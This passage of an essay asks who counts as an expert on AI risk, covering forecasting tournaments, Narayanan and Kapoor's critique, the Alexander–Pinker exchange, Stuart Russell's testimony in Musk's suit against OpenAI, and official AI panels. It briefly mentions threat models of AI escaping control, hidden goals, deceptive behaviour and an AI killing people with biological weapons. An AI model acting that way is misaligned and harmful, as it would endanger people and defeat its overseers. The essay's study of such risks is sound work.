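| Russell | Doctorate in computer science | Many | Since the 1980s | Many |
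| Bostrom | Doctorate in philosophy | Many, mostly outside technical AI | None | Many |
| Yudkowsky | None | Far fewer, mostly from work on AI safety | No notable system | Many, mostly outside academic journals |
| Musk | Bachelor's degree | None in AI | Founds and runs companies that build it | None |

If an expert is someone with a doctorate in AI or computer science, Hinton, LeCun and Russell are experts, and two of the three are worried about AI risk. Requiring decades of work on AI systems gives the same three. Accepting a doctorate in any field adds Bostrom, so three of the four are worried, and counting citations regardless of field gives the same four. If an expert is someone with many publications on AI safety, the experts are Russell, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who are all worried. This definition excludes LeCun, the leading sceptic. Only Russell meets all four criteria, and a US court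 has since had to assess his claim to expertise.

These six famous people are not a representative sample, and most of them are famous partly because of their warnings. But applying each rule to them does show that some arguments cannot work. No standard of technical achievement counts LeCun as an expert and leaves out Hinton, and the two disagree enormously about the danger, so it is wrong to say either that real AI researchers dismiss it or that all real experts fear it. Field cites LeCun as putting the chance of catastrophe below 1 percent, while International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hinton as saying that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. Hinton added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

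Yudkowsky is the hardest of the six to place. He is self-taught and attended neither high school nor university. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with his colleague Nate Soares. According to International Business Times' summary of the book, they argue that developers grow neural networks instead of designing them, cannot inspect what a network is planning, and cannot be sure that the goals they train into it will last once it can rewrite itself.

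There are good reasons to discount his word. No examiners have certified that he knows the field's methods, and he lacks the daily correction that comes from building systems that fail. He is also nearly certain of an outcome whose probability Hinton says nobody can estimate.

But some people with excellent credentials have taken Yudkowsky's ideas seriously. Steve Omohundro, a former professor of computer science on Slate Star Codex's 2015 list, cited his call for "friendly AI" and wanted a science to support it. David McAllester, another professor on the list, thought it prudent to consider the issue. When Field wanted a term that only people with highly specialised knowledge of AI safety would recognise, he used "coherent extrapolated volition", which Yudkowsky had coined. Goldman would count such appraisals as evidence, provided the appraisers reached them independently. They are much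 stronger evidence that Yudkowsky identified a real problem than that he is right about how it will end.

Musk has never worked as an AI researcher, so on technical questions his early warnings deserved no more weight than Hawking's. But he later co-founded OpenAI and founded a rival, xAI, so he must know a good deal about how such companies compete and what makes them cut corners. A legislator deciding how to regulate them might want to hear about that, while remembering that Musk runs one of the competitors.

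## Testing experts by their forecasts

Surveys record what AI researchers believe, but they cannot show whether researchers predict AI better than other people. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared experts and non-experts using 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They could not distinguish the two groups' predictions. Both groups most often predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and their predictions resembled older ones that had already failed.

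This was only a partial test of accuracy, because many of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012. But if the experts had known something that other people did not, their dates should have differed from other people's, and apparently they did not.

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He put the chance at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060. The reports behind these figures drew on AI research, neuroscience, economics, probability theory and history, and no job or credential covers all of these. No field of experts studied the question, so his full title puts "experts" in quotation marks. He compared relying only on people who build AI to relying on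 solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. They know part of the subject, but forecasting is a different activity from their work.

Karnofsky did not think people should wait for such a field to form. He agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but he expected transformative AI to resemble a slower and more serious COVID-19 pandemic, in which each year of preparation would matter. He also argued that a claim attracts its best critics only after people start taking it seriously. Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside machine learning researchers, economists and others to review several of its reports, which is close to what Ballantyne advises trespassers to do. Karnofsky himself raised the possibility that such reviews miss people who find the subject too silly to discuss.

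### The 2022 tournament

If forecasting is a separate skill, people who have it might predict AI better than AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute brought skilled forecasters and subject experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Superforecasters are chosen for proven accuracy in forecasting tournaments and usually lack domain expertise. The experts came from various fields relevant to human extinction, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, so only some of them worked on AI. The questions also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

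The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the organisers mixed the teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They could not pay anyone for being right about human extinction by 2100, so on long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no better way to predict others' forecasts than to look for the truth. It had worked about as well as ordinary scoring in a study of COVID-19 policies.

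Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* that the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead the two groups to agree on good predictions. They disagreed on most of the risks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) give the results for extinction caused by AI by 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

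| Chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.25% | Close to zero |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| 75th percentile | 12% | 1% |

The median AI expert thought extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. But at least a quarter of the AI experts gave a figure below the superforecasters' median, so a person's group does not reliably predict their estimate.

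After months of argument, the organisers wrote that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. For a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who disagreed about AI, so a large gap between their forecasts was to be expected. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The institute asked both groups to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and found that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

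The lack of movement over four months suggests that the superforecasters and the experts mostly disagreed about how to weigh information they already shared. In that time, the experts could have told the superforecasters any facts about AI they were missing, and could have learned any rules of good forecasting they had neglected themselves.

### Scoring the short-range questions

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. A common measure of accuracy for a single forecast is the Brier score:

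Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and domain experts 8.6 percent. The superforecasters therefore score (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and the experts score (0.086 − 1)², or 0.835. The experts' lower score is better, but both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would get by saying 50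 percent.

One surprise proves little, because events with a 2.3 percent chance sometimes happen. But both groups also underestimated scores on three standard tests of language models, and the superforecasters were further off on all three.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
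| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results favour the people with domain expertise, but less strongly than four independent results would. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who expected that improvement would have done well on every row.

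Another possible explanation is that some of the AI experts' advantage came from a general optimism about technology that happened to suit the period. Experts also expected climate technology to advance faster than superforecasters did, and there it made their forecasts less accurate. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

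The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of participants. Knowledge or practice therefore seems to help with predictions a few years ahead, although Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that it helps with long-range dates. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended existing trends, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The no-change formula did well because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, but it would have failed badly on the AI tests. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so a reader would usually have done better by pooling the forecasts than by choosing an expert.

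The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which questions the same people repeatedly. Its experts are highly cited computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists, and it also questions superforecasters and the public. In the first rounds, in 2025, the experts expected much faster progress than the public did. Experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar answers, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If so, readers who discount the typical expert's forecasts of AI capabilities as hype are making those forecasts less accurate.

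### Whether to put a number on extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the chance of extinction, whoever makes them. They argue that a probability needs to be justified, and that a forecaster can justify one to a sceptic in only three ways.

A forecaster can reason from a set of similar past events, called a reference class, as insurers do with car accidents. AI extinction has no reference class. People have proposed the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither helps estimate whether developers could lose control of a superintelligence. A forecaster can also reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement,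 which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the explanations that tournament participants gave and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a good track record can make up for a missing explanation. If someone announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe it just because that person had called many elections correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical argument that scoring cannot catch people who exaggerate rare dangers. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, predict different events and know the true probability of each one. The probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports the true probabilities. G does too, except that G reports anything below 1 percent as 1 percent, even a one-in-a-million danger.

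F is a better forecaster than G, but their scores would hardly differ. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent, and on those events G's error adds an average of about 0.00003 to the expected Brier score. Averaged over all events, the error adds about 0.0000003, while luck moves the score on any single event by about 0.3. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that F would score better than G.

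The figure of a trillion depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones and on the two forecasters predicting different events. A tester who asked only about rare events could catch G much sooner. If G gave a 1 percent chance to each of a thousand unrelated events, about ten should happen. If none did, G's figures would almost certainly be too high. The main obstacle to testing forecasts of extinction by AI this way is the missing reference class, since nobody has a thousand similar events.

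Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. They think self-selection affects forecasters as well as AI researchers, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They say anyone who must use the tournament's figures should use the superforecasters', because past research found domain experts to be worse forecasters. The institute's later results weaken that advice, since the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the experts were more accurate on AI.

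Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is about political legitimacy. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast behind the rule, and it owes them a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

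A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do. If it rejects a restriction, it acts as though the danger is too small, or the restriction too ineffective, to justify imposing it. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle for deciding what risk is acceptable, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

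A rough estimate of the risk is sometimes enough to settle a policy choice. Suppose a legislator thinks safety tests are justified if the chance of extinction this century is above one in a thousand, and a halt to AI development only if it is above one in ten. The legislator would support the tests and oppose the halt whether they accepted the median AI expert's estimate or the median superforecaster's, despite the eightfold difference between them. If the threshold for some other measure were one in a hundred, the expert's estimate would justify it and the superforecaster's would not, so the legislator would have to decide whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that even the superforecaster's 0.38 percent may be a vast overestimate.

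### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Forecasters can earn a track record by predicting results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, and that record can be compared with their views on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback in this area is slow and that it is hard to find short-range questions that stand in for long-range outcomes.

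An estimate of catastrophe combines at least two judgements: how likely very powerful AI is to arrive by some date, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does. Suppose a superforecaster gives powerful AI a 10 percent chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 3.8 percent chance of killing everyone. Her estimate of extinction is then 0.38 percent. If she raises the first figure to 50 percent after seeing the benchmark results, her estimate rises to 1.9 percent. She has corrected her mistake about progress, but she still can't tell from the benchmarks whether 3.8 percent was right. A colleague who had predicted every test score correctly could put that second figure at 0.1 percent or at 60 percent.

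Benchmarks are an imperfect guide even to the first judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where more than 1,300 people together estimated a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate-level examinations. They think such results don't even show whether AI will replace workers.

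More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and domain experts at 9 percent. If he does, the experts will again have been less wrong about what AI systems can do, but that would not establish how dangerous the systems are.

### Alexander and Pinker keep score

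Most public figures never enter a forecasting tournament, and their critics judge them by what they said years ago. In September 2026 Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker had expressed scepticism about AI catastrophe in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Neither is a specialist in AI, although Pinker has spent his career studying the human mind and Alexander is a psychiatrist.

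Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined on the grounds that formal debates are a spectator sport and reward clever remarks over accuracy. He liked bets, as Alexander did, but thought they should be on verifiable predictions. He still considered most doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the one in which an AI that makes paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. In his view, such stories treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

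In his own open letter, Alexander replied partly by reviewing Pinker's record. He said that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, around the time of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and again in 2022. In the 2022 exchange, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had pointed out that the models of the day could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes, while Alexander predicted that they would stop, and GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems could not infer that a person alive in the morning and evening was alive in the afternoon. He wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", but later models improved a great deal.

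Alexander uses this record to challenge Pinker's theory as well as his judgement. If intelligence were only a collection of separate skills, there would be no particular reason to expect a model that improved at one task to improve at others. But he cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect that to happen below human level.

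The scoring is informal, and Alexander chose which statements to score. Pinker attached no probabilities or dates to the remarks, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them, and "exponentially" is open to interpretation. But the direction of the error is clear, and Pinker seems to accept it. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染"AI 末日"无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, relays a report by the news site The Decoder that he admitted underestimating how capable language models would become and said he had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly.

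Technical training did not determine who got this right. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls that in 2022 Pinker, Marcus, Douglas Hofstadter and Ernest Davis were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Davis is a computer scientist who studies AI, and Alexander has no such background.

Pinker's mistakes are a good reason to give less weight to his opinion of what AI systems will be able to do. They are weaker evidence against his other main argument, that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. A system could become far more capable than he expected and still have no such desire. He also takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously and wants independent oversight. Alexander's correct prediction about arithmetic is not evidence about what a superintelligence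 would want.

In November, Pinker (2026) judged Alexander's forecasts in turn in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Alexander had helped write "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker observed that 2027, which "AI 2027" had given as the single most likely year, was about six weeks away. He also objected to Alexander's estimates that AI had between a one in five and a one in three chance of wiping out humanity. The satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker as calling such odds "moods with decimal points", a complaint close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

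Holding Alexander to the same standard is fair, but an uneventful 2027 would refute less than Pinker implies. The writers' median dates were later than 2027, and the passage that Pinker quotes places the killings in mid-2030. The probabilities are even harder to test. Anyone can score the forecasts only if humanity survives, and in that case a 20 percent forecast of extinction gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a 0.1 percent forecast gets almost exactly zero, a small difference that luck could easily explain.

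## Written tests of expertise: a US court and official panels

Alexander and Pinker judged each other by standards they chose themselves, but courts and governments have to write their standards down. In March 2026 a federal judge in California had to decide whether Stuart Russell could testify about the dangers of AI. Russell was the only one of the six famous people compared earlier who met all four criteria for expertise. The EU, the United Nations and the governments behind the International AI Safety Report also have written procedures for choosing experts.

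### Musk's lawsuit and the rules of evidence

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, mostly with Musk's money. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, its chief executive, claiming they had broken promises to keep it a nonprofit working for humanity's benefit. His lawyers hired Russell as an expert witness on AI and its risks. The risks mattered to Musk's case because they helped explain why anyone would want a charity rather than a for-profit company to control the technology.

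In US federal courts, the judge decides which expert opinions a jury may hear. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed on 25 March, summarises the test in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The witness must be qualified to give the opinion. The opinion must be relevant, meaning it would help the jury decide something the two sides dispute. It must also be reliable, meaning the expert's method or reasoning is sound, whether or not the judge agrees with the conclusion. Lawyers call this the Daubert test, after the 1993 Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Judges have broad discretion in applying it.

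Rule 403 applies to all kinds of evidence. It lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value (how much it helps prove a disputed fact). A gruesome photograph, for example, may make jurors angry at a defendant without helping them decide who committed the crime.

Jurors are in much the same position as Goldman's novice. Rule 702 gives them some protection by having the judge examine the basis of an expert's opinion before they hear it. But the judge is usually a novice too, and although she can often tell whether an expert has explained his reasoning, she can much less often tell whether it is right.

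### OpenAI's "doomer" argument

OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell's testimony. In its motion, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, the company called him a "prominent AI doomer" who had made a career of lectures warning that AI might kill off humanity. It also called his views dystopian and alarmist.

The Midas Project, a campaign group that had criticised OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, replied that Altman had signed the same 2023 statement on extinction as Russell. It also pointed to OpenAI's charter, which warns that the last stages of AGI development could become a race without enough safety precautions. OpenAI's lawyers were telling the court that concerns about such a race were irrelevant.

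The reply is a good answer to the "doomer" label. If warning about extinction makes someone too alarmist to be an expert, Altman is too alarmist to run OpenAI. The label also describes Russell's conclusion, whereas a court applying Rule 702 would examine how he reached it. But Altman's signature doesn't show that Russell had a sound basis for any particular estimate. Hinton takes extinction seriously but denies that anyone knows how to calculate its probability, and these positions are consistent.

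OpenAI's lawyers made a better argument at a hearing on 13 March. According to Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site, they said that Russell's opinions had too little scientific support and were only his personal views, though they did not dispute his academic credentials.

### Four opinions from one witness

Russell had summarised his evidence as four opinions. Gonzalez Rogers let the jury hear three of them.

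| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant to the facts in dispute | Admitted |
| Without investment and more progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Irrelevant to the facts in dispute | Admitted |
| AI companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the safety risks | Irrelevant, and based only on his say-so and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
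| If the risks are not adequately addressed, they could become potentially catastrophic | Irrelevant, speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

She found him qualified to testify about AI's power to transform society, its risks and the incentives behind it. He was a professor of computer science at Berkeley who had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, including on AI safety.

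That finding treats the risks of AI as one subject. According to the news agency AP, the dangers Russell listed in his testimony included racial and gender discrimination, job losses, misinformation, and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis. A labour economist would know more than Russell about job losses, and a psychiatrist would know more about psychosis. The court did not separate these topics before trial, so it was up to OpenAI's lawyers to point out in cross-examination where Russell had gone beyond his own field.

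OpenAI argued that Russell's evidence was irrelevant because he had formed no opinion about the company's safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers replied that his general evidence could still help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. Because Musk also had a for-profit AI company, she rejected the claim that the evidence was unfairly prejudicial. Presumably, jurors who learned that AI was dangerous would have reason to be wary of both sides.

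She admitted the opinion about incentives partly because of Russell's experience, citing his years in the field, his policy work on AI safety, and his role as a co-founder of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. She relied on an earlier case involving Victoria's Secret, in which an appeals court had accepted testimony based on forty years' experience in an industry. Russell had also cited the enormous private investment in AI.

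Experience is weak support for this opinion under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because a researcher who trains models or proves theorems gets little feedback on their understanding of what drives a company's board or a defence ministry. But the claim was modest, and the investment figures support it independently of Russell's intuition. If he had said that competition would make OpenAI skip a particular safety test, he would have needed evidence about OpenAI.

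### Why the judge excluded the opinion on catastrophe

In his written report, Russell cited estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction. At the March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years. Musk's lawyers said Russell cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk existed, and confirmed that he did not adopt the probabilities as his own opinion.

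If the chance of extinction each year is p, the chance over ten years is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 10 percent when p is 1 percent and about 26 percent when p is 3 percent. A juror who heard such figures from a Berkeley professor might well start thinking about her own children, and OpenAI's lawyer argued that the judge should exclude the figures for that reason.

Gonzalez Rogers gave two reasons for excluding the fourth opinion. One was that an expert cannot simply pass on hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says. The other side cannot question the person who made the statement. If a chief executive had told an interviewer that extinction was 20 percent likely, OpenAI's lawyers could ask Russell why he had quoted the number, but they could not ask the executive what it was based on. The judge treated press articles the same way elsewhere in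 the order. She excluded a former OpenAI board member's testimony about a *Wall Street Journal* article that the board member had not written, but allowed testimony about an *Economist* article that two former board members had written.

She also cited Rule 403, writing that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's probative value to the extent that the opinion relied on unsupported assertions about probabilities.

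The same order admitted a different uncertain estimate, by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value. OpenAI objected that Wazzan had used no accepted method and had picked the factors that suited him. But Wazzan had worked out the range himself, from Musk's share of the early funding, the stake Musk would have had under a 2017 proposal, his stake in xAI, and his nonfinancial help, and had explained why each factor mattered. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the question was not whether she agreed with him. She found the objection about method unpersuasive because valuing start-ups is unusual work and the facts were fairly novel, and she left the complaint about cherry-picking for the jury to weigh.

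So the lack of an established method does not automatically keep an estimate out of court. Wazzan could defend his estimate under questioning, while Russell had not analysed the extinction figures and did not claim them as his own. An expert who broke the risk into steps, gave a reason for each and defended the result might satisfy Rule 702. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody has good enough evidence for the steps, and a judge could agree. Rule 403 could also still exclude the testimony. That rule was less of a problem for Wazzan because an estimate of who created a company's value does not frighten people.

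### What the jury heard

The order was unclear about whether Russell could mention catastrophe without giving a probability. The judge had excluded his fourth opinion, which contained no number, but her reasons were mostly about numbers. The question came up on 30 April, during the first week of the trial. Piedmont Exedra, another Bay Area news site, reported that a slide Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared for Russell's testimony referred to the risk of a catastrophic event. When OpenAI objected, Molo argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event at all.

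This time she gave a different kind of reason, which was that the trial was about breach of charitable trust and she would not let it get sidetracked into the safety of AI. When Molo insisted that the risk was real, she answered that she believed he believed it. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, quotes her as saying that a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity.

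The order rejected a particular way of supporting the opinion that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the April decision kept the subject out of a dispute about a charity. Neither ruling decided whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so the case does not prove that fears of extinction are unscientific. The judge admitted Russell's other opinions, which allowed the jury to consider them but did not endorse them.

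The jury heard about extinction from Musk, a businessman with no record of AI research. AP reported that he got around the judge's guidance in his testimony, speaking of his "extreme concerns" about AI and raising the prospect that superhuman AI might one day kill everyone. He was explaining why he had wanted to found OpenAI, and for that purpose it did not matter whether his fear was justified. The computer scientist who could have explained the arguments behind that fear had to avoid the subject.

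Russell testified on 4 May. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) describes him as the only expert Musk called to address AI technology. He told the jury that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, and that this "winner take all" struggle itself threatened humanity. Punto Informatico's *L'unico esperto AI di Musk al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI* reports that OpenAI's lawyers established in cross-examination that he was not assessing the company's structure or its specific safety policies. That limit was fair, because a person can know why AI companies race without knowing whether one of them broke a promise to a donor.

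Musk's side paid Russell $5,000 an hour. Goldman would count this as an interest, but it is a weak reason to discount what Russell said, because he had given the same warnings publicly for years before the case began.

The jury reached its verdict on 18 May after deliberating for two hours. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the nine jurors found Musk had missed a three-year deadline for filing his claims, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its unanimous finding and dismissed the claims, according to DW, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Whether Musk had missed the deadline depended on what he had known and when, so Russell's evidence probably made no difference to the result.

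### Three official panels

In court, the two sides pick and pay the experts. Governments that want standing advice on AI have to choose the experts themselves, and three official bodies show different ways to do it.

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) created the panel and lets it send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model that may pose a risk across the EU. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) set out the requirements for applicants.

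The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) established the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which publishes one report a year on existing research into the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The resolution excludes military AI, so the panel cannot cover one of the main ways AI might cause harm.

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. The governments that attended a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for it, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, chairs it. More than 100 AI experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). A separate advisory panel of nominees from governments and international organisations comments on drafts.

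| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60, for two years, renewable | 40, for three years | Over 100 contributors, plus the advisory panel |
| Qualifications | A doctorate in a relevant area or equivalent experience, and proven scientific impact | "Outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields | Governments and organisations decide whom to nominate as advisers |
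| Disciplines | At least one of eight listed areas | AI and related fields, with an interdisciplinary perspective | Contributors from diverse disciplines |
| Independence | No job or contract with an AI provider; published declarations of interests | Disclosure of all conflicts of interest; no UN employees | The writers have full discretion over the content |
| Geography | One to three nationals of each EU and European Economic Area country, if suitable people apply; at least four-fifths of members from those countries | Geographical balance; at most two members of the same nationality; one co-chair each from a developed and a developing country | One adviser each from 29 nations, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
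| Who chooses | The European Commission | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints | The UK government chose the chair; governments and organisations nominate the advisers |

The EU's rules are the most specific. The eight areas include testing what models can do, assessing risk, cybersecurity, and measuring the computing power used in training. One covers what the Commission calls emergent risks, such as deceptive behaviour by models and loss of human control. Another includes chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Applicants need expertise in only one area, and they can qualify through research on AI's impacts without having trained a model. This partly addresses Yampolskiy's complaint that people ask the wrong experts, because the Commission looked for people who study how AI goes wrong and not just for good AI researchers. The Commission also lists forecasting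 of AI capabilities and risks as a relevant skill, but it does not ask applicants for a record of accurate forecasts.

The phrase "equivalent experience" allows for people without doctorates, but the requirement of proven scientific impact is probably harder for them to meet. The Cumbrian sheep farmers would have had experience but no scientific impact in the usual sense. The regulation gives people like them another way to be heard, because three panel members can ask the chair to arrange a public hearing with outsiders.

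### What the independence and nationality rules cost

Of the six famous people, Hinton, LeCun, Russell and Bostrom would probably meet the EU's standard for qualifications, Bostrom through his work on AI's impacts. But the EU's independence rule barred anyone employed by an AI provider, which would have excluded LeCun, who worked for Meta when applications closed in September 2025. The remaining three have all warned of catastrophe. The rule was not written to keep sceptics out, and sceptical professors were free to apply. Across the field, the rule could even favour sceptics, since Field and colleagues found that university researchers were more sceptical of explosive self-improvement than researchers at leading companies.

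A clearer drawback of the rule is that the panel loses knowledge. People at the leading companies can study new models before anyone else and know about results their employers never publish. To compensate, the regulation lets a panel member who is leading a task ask the AI Office to demand information from a company, though a third of the panel has to support the request and the Office can refuse it. The Commission also allows former employees to join. Applicants have to declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years, along with their current investments, and the Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints.

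The UN resolution requires disclosure but does not exclude company staff. It only limits the panel to two members from any one employer. The panel's reports may therefore offer better-informed advice about the newest systems, but readers have more reason to check who the members work for.

Nationality has no bearing on whether a person understands AI. Under the EU's quota, a fourth outstanding applicant from Germany has to go on a reserve list while a less accomplished applicant from a smaller country takes a seat. The regulation limits this problem by applying the minimum only where a country has a qualified applicant and the panel can still cover the subjects it needs. Ten of the 60 members on the European Commission's published list come from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, including two Canadians, two Americans and a Chinese national.

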